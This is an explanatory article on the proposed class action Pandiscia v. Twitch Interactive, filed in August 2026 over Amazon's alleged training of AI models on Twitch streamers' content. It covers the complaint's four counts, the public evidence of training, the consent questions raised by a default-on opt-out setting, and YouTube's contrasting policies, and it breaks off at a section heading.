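# The class action against Twitch and Amazon over AI training on streamers' content

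## Twitch, Amazon and the lawsuit of August 2026

Warren Pandiscia, a streamer from Connecticut, sued the streaming service Twitch and its owner, Amazon, on 20 August 2026 in the US federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Pandiscia v. Twitch Interactive, Inc.*, he alleges that Amazon trained generative AI models on Twitch users' streams, recorded videos and chat without asking or paying them. The suit is a proposed class action on behalf of Pandiscia and what he believes are millions of other creators. The court has not yet decided whether he may represent them.

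### Twitch and its streamers

Twitch is a service where people broadcast live video, most often of themselves playing video games, while viewers watch and type messages in a chat. It grew out of Justin.tv, a general broadcasting site that Justin Kan founded in 2007. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Twitch began as that site's gaming category and became a separate site in 2011, and Amazon bought it in August 2014 for $970 million. Musicians, artists and people filming their daily lives now stream there too. YouTube is bigger, but Fortune (2023) reported that Twitch was more widely regarded as the leader in live game streaming.

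Each streamer broadcasts from a channel, which contains the live stream, recordings of past streams (Twitch calls them VODs, for "videos on demand"), short clips, highlights, viewers' chat messages, and the text and images on the channel's page. The term "channel content" covers all of this. Finet explains in *Twitch Streamers Sue Over Alleged Use of Their Content* that streamers can earn money from it through subscriptions, advertising and tips. Twitch shares in that revenue.

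Pandiscia's lawyers say Twitch had more than 55 million monthly visitors and over a million broadcasters when Amazon bought it. In 2026, they say, it had more than 240 million monthly users, and between 3.2 million and 6.9 million creators went live each month. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, took these figures from the complaint. The range for creators is so wide that it probably reflects several outside estimates, and Twitch has not confirmed it in court.

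A generative AI model is a program that produces text, audio, images or video. To train one, a developer runs very large amounts of such material through it and, after each batch, adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that its output comes closer to the material. The model can then produce new material of the same general kind on request.

### From rumour to filing

The first public report came from Zach Bussey, a streamer who also covers the industry in a weekly newsletter. On 31 July 2026 he posted that Twitch and Amazon were "apparently planning to use streams to train Generative AI". He cited several unnamed sources, expected an announcement in the coming months, and thought that creators might be able to opt out of some of the training. WpStream's *Twitch's terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway*, published within days, pointed out how hedged the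 post was and that neither company had made a statement. WpStream sells video hosting to broadcasters, so it could benefit from their unease. On 1 August, a commentator posting as ashnichrist argued that the plan was plausible whether or not Bussey was right. Stream archives are attractive as training material because they combine video, sound and chat, and show people reacting to one another unscripted.

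Confirmation came much sooner than Bussey had expected. On Wednesday 12 August, Twitch's support account announced on X that creators could now opt out of having their channel content used to train generative AI models "across Amazon". 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* quoted the new setting's label: "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon." Twitch had turned this setting, which is at the centre of the dispute, on for every account. Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, took questions about it on the company's live show the same day. When a viewer asked why creators had to opt out instead of opting in, Minton replied, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in."

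That day, Twitch also rewrote the parts of its terms of service and privacy notice that cover how it may use creators' material. When users asked Minton the same day whether Amazon had already trained on their content, he said he did not know. Pandiscia dates the training to 2024 at the latest, based on a remark Minton made at an industry event that year.

Pandiscia's lawyers filed the lawsuit eight days after the announcement. Finet puts the gap at a little over two weeks, but the dates do not support that. According to PPC Land's timeline, the lawyers last opened several of the Twitch pages they cite on 19 August, the day before they filed. Courthouse News, a legal news service, first reported the suit, according to Engadget's *Twitch and Amazon hit with lawsuit for training AI with streamers' content*.

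Pandiscia alleges that Twitch "made no announcement before enabling the setting for every account", and he credits Bussey with discovering it. Twitch did announce the setting on X on 12 August, so anyone who followed its support account could have learned of it the day it arrived. The post does not contradict Pandiscia's allegation, which is that creators received no email or pop-up and had no chance to refuse before the setting was turned on.

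### The plaintiff, the defendants and the four counts

Pandiscia lives in Fairfield County, Connecticut, and is a small streamer by Twitch's standards. In about ten years on the service, he has gained a little over 900 followers and streamed for more than 1,000 hours, mostly building LEGO sets and playing video games. He says he has spent tens of thousands of dollars on equipment, props and subscriptions, and that he turned the setting off once he learned of it. The law firms Almeida Law Group and Sterlington represent him.

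The defendants are Twitch Interactive, Inc., of San Francisco, and Amazon.com, Inc., of Seattle. The plaintiff lives in Connecticut but is suing in San Francisco because Twitch's terms of service require disputes with users to be heard there, under California law. The Class Action Fairness Act allows him to sue in federal court. It covers large class actions in which more than $5 million is at stake and at least one class member comes from a different state than a defendant. PPC Land noticed that his lawyers describe Twitch as a Delaware corporation in one paragraph and a California corporation in another. The error should not keep the case out of federal court, since he and Twitch are from different states either way.

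The complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is 37 pages long in this case and has no exhibits. It contains four counts, each a separate legal claim that can succeed or fail without the others. The fullest account of which company each one targets is in The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training*:

- Breach of implied contract, against Twitch alone: by its dealings with creators Twitch took on an unwritten promise to use their content only within the relationship it had disclosed to them, and it broke that promise.
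- Unjust enrichment, against both companies: they kept a benefit, free training material, that fairness requires them to pay for or return.
- Breach of express contract, against both companies: they went beyond the uses that Twitch's written terms allowed and broke commitments in its privacy notice.
- Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), against both companies: taking content for training by default and without disclosure was an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice under section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

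The first count also covers the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which California law reads into every contract. It bars each side from depriving the other of the contract's intended benefits. Pandiscia pleads unjust enrichment "in the alternative", so that he still has a claim if the court finds that no contract governs the matter.

The lawsuit makes no copyright claim, unlike many others over AI training. Twitch streams are not registered with the US Copyright Office, and US law generally requires registration before the owner of an American work can sue for infringement. Pandiscia cites California's wiretapping statute only within the UCL count, as one of the laws the companies allegedly broke, and does not sue under it directly.

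### How a case like this proceeds

Everything in a complaint is an untested allegation. Pandiscia pleads one of his central claims "on information and belief", meaning that he thinks it is true but cannot yet prove it. The claim is that Twitch content is among the proprietary data Amazon used for a video model.

Some press coverage lost this distinction. PC Gamer's *Twitch hit with class-action lawsuit over Amazon AI training* said that Amazon "was caught training its generative AI using Twitch stream content". Gamereactor's *Twitch faces class-action lawsuit over training AI using streamers' footage* reported as fact that the models had been trained on thousands of creators' broadcasts. Twitch's announcement confirmed only that Amazon could train on channel content unless the creator opted out. It did not establish which recordings, if any, Amazon had already used. The legal press was more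 careful. Writing in Law360 the day after the filing, Kim (2026) called the suit a "proposed" class action and attributed its claims to the streamer.

The defendants must respond to the complaint, either by filing an answer that admits or denies each allegation or by first asking the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved anything. In November 2026, for example, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a proposed class action by YouTube users against the video-generation company Runway AI, but did not find that Runway had done what the users allege. *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* (Lidgett, 2026) reports that the judge found the copyright-law allegations sufficient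 at that stage.

Rulings at this stage are often mixed. On 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed some of the claims in Amazon's amended complaint against the AI company Perplexity and let others go forward (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Judges commonly give plaintiffs at least one chance to repair a claim that fails, so a first dismissal need not end a case.

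If any count survives, full discovery begins, and each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This stage matters a great deal to Pandiscia because Amazon holds the records of what its developers trained on, and he has no other legal means of compelling the company to produce them. Discovery is also slow. In July 2025 Voxer filed a patent suit in Delaware against Amazon and Twitch, and the scheduling order on Justia's *Voxer, Inc. et al v. Amazon.com, Inc. et al* (2025) gives the parties until November 2027 to finish gathering facts. Patent cases follow their own schedules, but two years or more would not be unusual for a dispute about training data either.

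Class certification usually comes after at least some discovery. To win certification, Pandiscia will have to persuade the judge that the creators' claims have enough in common for one trial to settle them together. Until he does, his own claims are the only ones before the court, and a defeat would not ordinarily bind anyone else. After certification, the defendants would face the claims of the whole group at once.

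The judge may decide the case on the written evidence if the important facts are not in real dispute (summary judgment). Otherwise the case goes to trial, and Pandiscia has demanded a jury. The losing side can appeal. The parties may settle at any point, but a settlement on behalf of a certified class needs the judge's approval.

### The docket in December 2026

The last detailed reports on the case's filings and orders date from late August. The Next Web found that the court had not yet assigned a judge. *Twitch AI Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reported that by 27 August neither company had filed an answer or a motion and the court had not certified a class. Neither company commented when Courthouse News asked. By early December, no outlet appears to have reported a judge's assignment, a motion to dismiss, an amended complaint or a ruling.

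The lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff has 90 days to serve the complaint, or formally deliver it to the defendants. The defendants then have 21 days to respond, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if they agree to waive formal service. If Pandiscia's lawyers served the complaint promptly, a response would have been due in September or October. If they used all 90 days, it could be due as late as 9 December, or later with a waiver or an agreed extension. So the docket quite possibly contains a first motion that no journalist has written about. Checking requires PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, because the Northern District of California's *Recently Filed Case Documents* page covers only the previous seven days.

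There is also no report of a second lawsuit over training on Twitch content. The most similar case is a proposed class action that YouTube creators filed against Amazon in Seattle in April 2026. They allege that Amazon got around YouTube's technical protections to collect millions of videos for a text-to-video product (Berg, 2026, *YouTube Creators Say Amazon Scrapes Videos To Train AI*). Pandiscia's lawyers cite an amended complaint of 30 June in what seems to be the same case, *Ted Entertainment, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, and argue that Amazon, by contrast, had no need to break into Twitch because it owned the platform and the videos were already on its servers.

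## What is known about Amazon's training on Twitch content

All four counts assume that Amazon trained AI models on class members' content. The public evidence supports a narrower claim, that by 2024 Amazon was at least experimenting with Twitch content as training data. No public evidence shows that Amazon trained any released model on Twitch streams, or that it used Pandiscia's channel for training.

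### What Twitch's executives have said

The best evidence is an answer that Mike Minton, then Twitch's chief monetization officer, gave at a 2024 event hosted by the technology news outlet The Information. Asked whether Amazon uses Twitch to train AI models, he replied, "Yeah, for sure." TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers an AI training opt-out* (2026) reports that he added that this happened within the bounds of user trust and of privacy rules, which vary around the world, and that "we have a role to play in that". According to The Next Web, the complaint also quotes him describing the use as "in a prototyping, not in any kind of production scale, capacity".

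The Information, which hosted the event, reported in its round-up, *TikTok Shop, Twitch + AI, Ty Haney*, that Amazon was testing the use of Twitch content to train its models. This supports the qualified version. TechSpot omitted the qualification and said in its headline that Amazon had used streamers' content "for years". The remark does not establish that, because an experiment running in 2024 may have ended that year.

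Minton was a senior manager speaking in public two years before anyone sued, and he had no obvious reason to invent the practice. But he ran Twitch's revenue business and did not train Amazon's models, so he may have known about the work only second-hand. The federal rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use an employee's statements about their work against the employer. Minton worked for Twitch, so Amazon can argue that his remark is not evidence against Amazon.

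By August 2026 he was saying much less. He said he did not know what Amazon had used. According to Aftermath's *Twitch Says Quiet Part Out Loud*, he also told viewers of the live show that "Twitch has not been training models" and that he could not speak for Amazon. Mary Kish, Twitch's head of community, said on the same broadcast, "We do know that it's being used to train models." Her remark sounds like confirmation that training was under way, but viewers had been asking how Amazon planned to use their content, so she may have meant only that the new setting allowed training.

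These statements could all be true. Amazon may have built a prototype in 2024, and Minton may never have learned what happened to it. His denial also doesn't rule out that Twitch handed over recordings without training anything itself. This matters for the implied-contract count, which is only against Twitch. Twitch could have broken a promise to creators by supplying their content, even if Amazon did all the training.

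PPC Land reports that Pandiscia's lawyers use the 2024 remark to argue that the companies knew privacy law and user trust limited this kind of training, but continued it for two more years without disclosing it. That argument depends on the training having continued after 2024, which the remark cannot show.

Twitch's help pages are mostly about the future. The FAQ quoted in Aftermath's *Amazon Wants To Use Twitch Streams To Train AI* describes "future training" of Amazon models that generate text, audio, images or video. Its example is that a streamer's audio might help refine speech-to-text models, which would improve captions on Twitch and across Amazon. This is weak evidence of past training, but it suggests that Twitch was thinking about audio at least as much as video generation, which is the focus of Pandiscia's lawyers.

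### Prototypes, product features and released models

"Training on Twitch content" could mean several things, and the differences matter for the case. Minton's word "prototyping" suggests an experimental model that Amazon never released. Building one still involves copying recordings and training the model on them, so creators might have a claim. But Amazon earns nothing directly from a model it does not sell. Pandiscia's proposed class covers only creators whose content was used to train Amazon's "AI products", and Amazon could argue that a prototype is not a product.

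Much of the AI that streamers see on Twitch does not involve training on their streams. According to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams*, Minton said that Twitch transcribes nearly all the audio on the site, partly to produce stream summaries and to help AutoMod, its automatic moderation tool. To transcribe a stream, Twitch runs a finished model on it, which does not change the model. Minton said Twitch's features use pre-existing models, so an AI-written summary of a broadcast is not evidence of training. The FAQ says that AutoMod and captions do not retain streamers' material to train generative models.

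Product improvement, however, such as the captioning in Twitch's example, could involve training on streamers' content. Amazon would be doing this if it refined a speech-to-text model on their audio, even though the model would produce only transcripts. Twitch's definition of generative AI covers models that generate text, so it includes such a model.

Pandiscia would gain most from proof that Amazon trained a generative model on streams and then sold access to the model, but he has less evidence of this use than of any other.

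### Nova Reel and the word "proprietary"

Pandiscia's lawyers name one Amazon model, Nova Reel. Amazon launched it in December 2024 and sold it through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, charging by the second of generated video. Customers entered a text description, with or without a reference image, and the model generated a video of up to six seconds in the first version or up to two minutes in the second. Nova Reel is an obvious model to suspect because video generators are trained on large amounts of video, and Amazon owns Twitch, which hosts a great deal of it.

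Amazon has disclosed little about the data it used to train Nova Reel. *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), a service card from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists "licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate". Pandiscia alleges a link between Twitch and Nova Reel only on information and belief, and his allegation depends on the word "proprietary".

We can't learn much from the word "proprietary", because Amazon also owns a film studio and makes programmes for Prime Video, and it could call any of that footage proprietary. The phrase also seems to be standard wording. The same list appears in AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the card for a model that produces only text, and AWS uses a similar list in its general disclosure about generative AI development. Twitch's new privacy notice links to an Amazon document with the same title as that disclosure,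 but the link was broken when Pandiscia's lawyers tried it on 20 August.

Twitch recordings may not belong in the "proprietary" category. Streamers generally keep ownership of what they make, and Twitch uses it under the content licence, so Amazon could just as well call the recordings "licensed". Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* reports that the YouTubers suing over the same model object to a different category on the list, "publicly available".

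Nova Reel's purpose is another reason for doubt. Amazon designed it to produce realistic footage for uses such as advertising and product design, and trained it on captioned videos of objects. Video game footage is not ideal for this because it contains rendered graphics, menus and scores. Streams of people cooking, walking around a city or building LEGO sets, as Pandiscia does, would suit it better. Nova Reel also does not support audio, so the sound from game footage would be useful mainly as a source of captions.

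Twitch's audio would be more useful for speech models. Amazon's technical report on its Nova 2 family describes Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model that holds spoken conversations in real time. Pandiscia's lawyers do not name it, and there is no public evidence that Amazon trained it on Twitch content either.

Outside reviewers have not been able to supply the missing information. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, from a Stanford centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave Amazon zero for identifying its main sources of licensed data. Amazon mentioned only one agreement, with the New York Times. Asked how it acquires data, Amazon listed licensing, web crawling, synthetic generation and human annotation. It did not list data from its existing products and services, which the question offered as a possible answer. That omission counts slightly against Pandiscia, though Amazon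 may not have meant its list to be complete.

Amazon has also published a summary of the training data for Nova 2 Lite. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, gave the summary's section on user data 0% for clarity and 42% for completeness. The summary's vagueness helps explain why Pandiscia's lawyers have so little to cite, but it is not evidence that Amazon used Twitch content to train a different model.

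Amazon retired Nova Reel on 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*, so outsiders can no longer test whether it produces anything that resembles a Twitch stream. Such a test would have proved little, because a model could have learned Twitch's look from clips that people reposted on YouTube.

### The VidLA paper

Pandiscia's lawyers also cite a March 2024 research paper to show how Amazon gathers video. *VidLA* (Rizve, Fei and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a model that matches videos with written descriptions. Such a model can find the right clip for a search phrase, but it does not generate video.

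The team, who listed Amazon email addresses, started with 20 million YouTube videos from an existing collection, YT-Temporal-1B. They cut these into about 800 million clips: 496 million averaging 13 seconds, 212 million averaging 30 seconds and 100 million averaging a minute. Multiplying each count by its average length gives 1.7 to 1.8 million hours per group, so the 800 million clips are largely the same footage cut three times.

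The researchers paired each clip with two pieces of text, one based on what people said in it and the other on what it showed. They then trained the model to produce similar numerical representations for a clip and its own text, and different ones for mismatched clips and text. On MSR-VTT, a standard test of video search, the model ranked the correct video first for 55.6% of descriptions, compared with 50.1% for the best earlier method of comparable size. Its lead was larger on two tests with longer videos, at 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points.

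In smaller experiments, the model ranked the right video first 53.5% of the time when it used text from both speech and visual descriptions, compared with 50.1% using speech alone and 48.9% using visual descriptions alone. When the researchers did not summarise long texts, the score fell to 36.3%. Training on more clips improved the results.

None of the 20 million videos came from Twitch. The paper shows that by early 2024 Amazon researchers could turn huge amounts of ordinary video with a lot of speech into training data, and that they had reason to want more of it. Twitch could have supplied plenty of it. If the 3.2 million creators in the complaint's lower estimate each streamed for one hour a month, they would produce more footage in a month than the VidLA collection contains.

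The paper's use of YouTube is also weak evidence against Pandiscia. Researchers with easy access to Twitch's archive would have had less need for YouTube, but academic researchers often prefer public collections because others can check and compare the results. Rizve and colleagues say they chose theirs because it was the largest publicly available. Neither document connects VidLA to Nova Reel. The service card describes a shared numerical space for text and images, which is a related but common technique.

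### How a stream could become training data

VidLA's method gives a realistic picture of how Amazon could process Twitch streams, if it did so:

1. **Recording.** The streamer's software sends live video to a Twitch server, which converts it into formats that viewers' devices can play. Chat messages pass through Twitch's servers too. Twitch can save both with their timing, but it keeps most past broadcasts on channels for only a limited time. To train on older streams, Amazon would have needed copies that survived.
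2. **Transcription.** A speech-to-text model writes down what people say and when. Twitch already does this for nearly all its audio. Rizve and colleagues used subtitles that came with the videos and had another model add punctuation.
3. **Cutting into clips.** They cut their videos where sentences ended. At 13 seconds a clip, the 1,000 hours that Pandiscia says he has streamed would yield about 270,000 short clips.
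4. **Captioning.** Speech is often a poor guide to the picture: a streamer may talk about dinner while fighting a dragon. The VidLA team therefore had a model describe roughly one frame every ten seconds, and a language model condensed the descriptions into a short caption.
5. **Filtering.** Developers remove unsuitable material, which on Twitch might include "starting soon" screens, repeated footage, copyrighted music and personal information. To respect the opt-out setting, Amazon would also have to exclude channels that had turned it off, here or earlier.
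6. **Training.** The developer trains the model on the clips and their text. The finished model does not contain the clips as separate files, so nobody can look inside it for a list of the channels it learned from.

### What gameplay, speech and chat could teach a model

Gameplay shows a model how a scene changes in response to what a player does. Microsoft researchers, for example, trained Muse, a model they described in *Nature* in 2025, on images and controller inputs from the equivalent of more than seven years of play in one game, *Bleeding Edge*. Muse can generate new gameplay sequences from a given starting point.

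Microsoft had the controller inputs because one of its studios made the game. A normal Twitch recording shows a character jump, but not which button the player pressed. A team led by NVIDIA partly solved this problem for NitroGen, a game-playing model it released in December 2025. The team collected 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, choosing videos with a picture of the player's controller on screen, and used software to read the button presses from it. Some Twitch streamers show such a display, so Amazon could use the same method on part of the archive. It could still use the other footage to train a video generator on how games look and move.

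Streamers' speech is useful for other reasons. People on Twitch interrupt one another, use slang, laugh and talk over game noise, which makes them harder to transcribe than someone reading a script. A speech-to-text model would probably improve if trained on this speech, and a conversational model could learn timing and tone from it.

Chat adds the audience's reactions. In 2017 Cheng-Yang Fu and colleagues trained a model to find highlights in *League of Legends* tournaments, using both the broadcasts and their Twitch chat. A burst of messages can mark a funny or dramatic moment that the picture alone would not reveal. However, messages arrive several seconds late, and many are jokes, spam or replies to other viewers. Chat would have little value for Nova Reel, but it could have considerable value for a model that writes chat messages or picks out clips.

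### The records that would settle it

The most useful records in discovery would be Amazon's lists of the datasets behind each model and their sources. Pandiscia's lawyers would need them for Amazon's speech, image and captioning models as well as Nova Reel, since a search limited to Nova Reel could miss the uses Twitch content is best suited to. A list that included a Twitch dataset would provide direct evidence in place of the guess about "proprietary" data.

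Storage and transfer logs could show whether Amazon's AI teams copied Twitch recordings, transcripts or chat, and when. Agreements and privacy reviews between the two companies could show what they approved and for what purpose. Those records would also help check Minton's claim that Twitch was not training models, and show whether Twitch supplied the material for someone else to train on.

The lawyers would want the plans and data for the 2024 prototype, and the record of what happened to the model afterwards. If Amazon deleted both the model and the data, the case might be limited to a short internal experiment, but if engineers reused either in a product, the prototype could connect Twitch to something Amazon sold. Minton could explain under oath what he meant in 2024, but someone who worked on the models would probably know more.

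Pandiscia also needs records that identify individual channels. Proof that Amazon trained on "Twitch data" would not show whose streams it used, and a sample of streams could easily have left out a channel as small as his. If his channel appears in none of the datasets, he would not belong to the class he is asking to represent.

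## Whether a setting that is on by default counts as consent

Twitch turned the AI training setting on by default and left creators to turn it off, rather than asking them yes or no. Whether that counts as consent affects several parts of the case. Pandiscia's proposed class covers only creators whose content Amazon used without consent, and a claim under the wiretapping law he cites depends on whether everyone in a conversation agreed.

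### Consent, silence and licences

To consent, a person must learn what someone proposes to do and then do something, such as ticking a box, that shows they accept it. The federal appeals court that covers California uses a similar test for online contracts. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), it held that a website's terms bind users who don't know of them only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice and the user does something that clearly shows assent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that India's data protection law requires a "clear affirmative action" for consent.

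Failing to object differs from agreeing because the person does nothing to express agreement and often receives no notice. Someone who leaves a setting on may approve of it, dislike it too mildly to bother changing it, or never have heard of it. American contract law sometimes treats silence as acceptance, mainly when a person had a fair chance to refuse a benefit but took it, knowing what the other side expected in return.

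A licence is permission that someone gives in advance, usually in a contract, for a range of later uses, so the company that holds it need not ask again before each one. If the wording was broad enough, a streamer who accepted Twitch's terms years ago may have permitted a use that nobody mentioned at the time.

Twitch may not need the setting to count as consent if its content licence already covered AI training. In that case, the setting let creators opt out of something Twitch was entitled to do. If the licence did not cover training, a setting that many creators never touched could hardly count as their permission.

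### What the setting controls

The "Training for Generative AI" switch is near the bottom of the Security and Privacy page in a user's account settings. Changing it on the website also changes it in the mobile app. *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), published by LiveReacting, which sells streaming tools, quotes Twitch's help article at length. The setting covers all of a creator's channel content, including viewers' chat. According to Engadget, Minton said that turning the setting off does not make a channel harder for viewers to find.

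Twitch promises that once a creator opts out, their content will not be used in future training of any Amazon model "whose purpose is to generate or synthesize text, audio, images, or video". Amazon could arguably still train a model like VidLA on the streams of people who had opted out, because its purpose is to match videos with descriptions rather than to generate content.

Many AI features continue after a streamer opts out. LiveReacting lists AutoMod, captions, recommendations and help with sponsorship campaigns. Twitch said that turning off safety tools for one person would weaken them for everyone, according to DeFelice's *Twitch Adds AI Training Opt-Out Setting for Streamers*. Twitch's assurance that AutoMod and captions do not retain material for training does not cover recommendations or sponsorship tools. In September, Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that AI also checks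 stream transcripts for material that might not suit an advertiser, according to NDTV Sports' *Twitch AI Controversy Explained As Platform Uses AI To Check Streamers* (2026). The opt-out setting does not appear to affect those checks.

The opt-out applies only to future training. A creator who opts out can keep old recordings out of the next model, but Twitch offers no way to withdraw them from earlier training or remove their influence from a finished model.

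The channel owner's setting determines whether chat messages on that channel can be used for AI training. It applies to every viewer's messages, including those from viewers who have opted out themselves.

Some users say the switch does not stay off. Velasco (2026), in *Twitch Sparks Backlash For Enrolling Streamers In Amazon AI Training*, wrote that many people had found it back on when they checked again, even on the desktop site, which seemed more reliable than the app. NDTV Profit's *'Nobody Would Opt-In'* carried similar reports. Neither article gives a count or an explanation from Twitch, and the page may simply have failed to save the change. If the fault is real, Twitch's logs should record who tried to opt out, and those people refused consent even if the page later showed the switch as on.

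### The case that creators never agreed

Pandiscia's argument has three premises:

1. Twitch did not tell creators about the training before 12 August 2026.
2. A creator who leaves a default setting alone has not agreed to it.
3. Twitch expected creators to refuse if it asked them.

The evidence for the lack of notice is good. Twitch announced the setting only on the day it arrived, and nobody has produced an earlier message to users about training. Minton's 2024 remark was public, but an answer at an industry event did not notify millions of streamers. According to BGR's *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*, one reason Twitch gave for not emailing users was that not everyone reads email. That is a poor reason, since an email would still have reached many creators who do not follow Twitch's support account.

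Twitch's best reply is that its terms gave it permission, so it did not need to announce each use. Pandiscia's lawyers answer that an opt-out would be meaningless if the licence already allowed training, according to PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026). This answer is weak because companies often let customers refuse things the company is entitled to do, such as sending marketing emails. The opt-out could be a concession to unhappy users.

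The second premise is right in general, but Twitch can reply that creators are free to switch the setting off or leave. This reply is somewhat persuasive for the period after 12 August, because a streamer who read about the setting, left it on and kept broadcasting looks a little like someone who has accepted a condition. The reply fails for earlier training, when there was no switch, and it is weak for creators who still haven't heard of the setting.

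Leaving Twitch is also difficult, because a streamer who moves to another service will probably lose part of their audience and the subscription income that comes with it. PPC Land cites a French competition authority opinion from February 2026, which found that 80% of video creators had weak or very weak bargaining power against the platforms they depend on. Aftermath reported that when a viewer suggested on the 12 August show that people might leave, Kish replied that "going other places won't absolve you of this", because the practice was standard across the industry. She was defending Twitch, but if she was right, staying on Twitch is weak evidence of whether a creator accepts AI training.

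### "Nobody would opt in"

The third premise depends mostly on Minton's remark that nobody would opt in. Viewers of the show replied that this meant nobody wanted it.

Minton's remark could mean that creators object to AI training and would say no, or that hardly anyone looks for a new setting and turns it on, whatever they think of it. The rest of what he and Kish said supports the first reading. He called the change "very upsetting to the community", and Kish said she had expected the reaction. She had opted her own channel out because she knew her viewers would disapprove, while Minton said he would probably leave the setting on if he were a streamer.

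Twitch could also see opposition on its own feedback forum, where nearly 14,000 people voted within hours of the announcement for a request to make the setting opt-in, according to Engadget. Aftermath reports that a request was already on the forum when the show began, so some of the votes may have come earlier. When viewers raised the request, Kish said, "There's no misunderstanding." The voters were not a random sample, though, and 14,000 is less than half a percent of the 3.2 million creators in the complaint's lower monthly estimate.

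Minton's defence was that "almost every service in the world is on by default" and that Twitch was unusual in letting people refuse. The second claim is only partly right. Engadget pointed out that Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including live streams, without offering an opt-out. But LinkedIn introduced a switch much like Twitch's in 2024, also on by default. A common practice may affect what users should expect, but it cannot show that a particular user agreed.

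An expectation that creators would refuse does not prove that any individual creator did. It mainly helps Pandiscia by making it hard for Twitch to argue that it took creators' silence as consent. Velasco suggested that Twitch could have offered perks or payment for opting in, which would have given it explicit consent from at least some streamers.

### How much defaults change what people choose

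Research on privacy choices helps explain why silence is poor evidence of agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises work by Acquisti and colleagues, who found that people judge privacy against their starting point. When a company tracks people by default, privacy feels like an extra and few will pay for it, whereas people who start out private see tracking as a loss and few will accept compensation for it. The same person can therefore end up sharing data or not, depending on the company's default setting.

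Several experiments have measured how defaults affect consent to cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors whether a website may track them. In the second experiment of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants visited news websites whose banners nudged them towards privacy, and they agreed to 53.2% of the requests. A privacy-friendly default roughly halved the odds of agreeing (odds ratio 0.47, 95% credible interval about 0.36 to 0.60). If 60 out of 100 people would otherwise have agreed, an effect of that size would reduce the number to about 41. The default did not measurably change how much control people felt they had over their data.

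*Reconsidering privacy choices* reports an online experiment in which participants decided whether to log in, which would link their sensitive answers to their identity. Fewer logged in when they had to make an active choice or when the default protected them. The default's effect grew rather than faded as participants saw the choice repeatedly.

The closest evidence on AI training comes from websites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined the signals that sites, including Czech, Slovak and Hungarian ones, use to tell AI developers not to train on their pages. The opt-out was on for 60% to 95% of a software or hosting provider's sites when the provider turned it on by default, but for at most 2.1% when site owners had to turn it on themselves.

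This was not an experiment, and the paper did not measure what the owners wanted. Some may have stayed in because they hoped to appear in AI search results. Twitch streamers might also opt out more often, since the announcement caused a public row and the switch takes only a minute to find. But the gap is so large that a low opt-out rate on Twitch would be very weak evidence of how many creators approve. Kish expected the opt-out numbers to help show that the community was against AI, according to TechRadar's *‘If it was opt in, nobody would opt in’*. A low number could just as easily lead Amazon to conclude, wrongly, that creators approve.

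Defaults also make Minton's prediction less informative, because even if few people turned a setting on, that would not prove the rest objected to it. People sometimes say yes when asked directly. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the cookie banners people saw. Without any manipulative design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many users to choose one that was easier to reach.

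Many users in that experiment closed the banner without choosing, and a survey found widespread confusion about what closing it does. Even so, Farronato and colleagues estimated that, if every website must ask separately, users are best off when the banner shows all the options clearly and treats a failure to answer as acceptance. This is the best argument for Twitch in the research, since it means an "on" default can sometimes serve users well. But it concerns banners that appear in front of the user. Twitch put its switch at the bottom of a settings page, and most people care much less about cookies than about the use of their voice and face to train a model.

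### YouTube's two policies

A large video service can ask first, as YouTube does for training by outside companies. The setting is off unless the creator turns it on, according to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*. The creator can then allow particular companies or all of them. YouTube may share a video only if every other rights holder has also agreed, and it publishes each video's status so that developers can check it. It does not arrange payment.

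Google has confirmed that it trains its own models, including Gemini and the video generator Veo 3, on YouTube videos. According to Engadget, Google says it uses only a subset of the catalogue, but it doesn't tell channel owners which videos it has used or let them opt out.

The better policy for comparison depends on whether Amazon counts as an outsider to Twitch. If the two are one business, Twitch's creators have more choice than YouTube's because they can refuse. Minton encouraged this view by stressing that Twitch does not resell data to other companies. Pandiscia's lawyers stress that Amazon is a separate legal entity. On that view, Twitch opened its creators' content to another company by default, which YouTube does not do. The comparison cannot establish what Twitch's users agreed to, but it weakens any suggestion that asking first would be impractical.

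### The European guidelines

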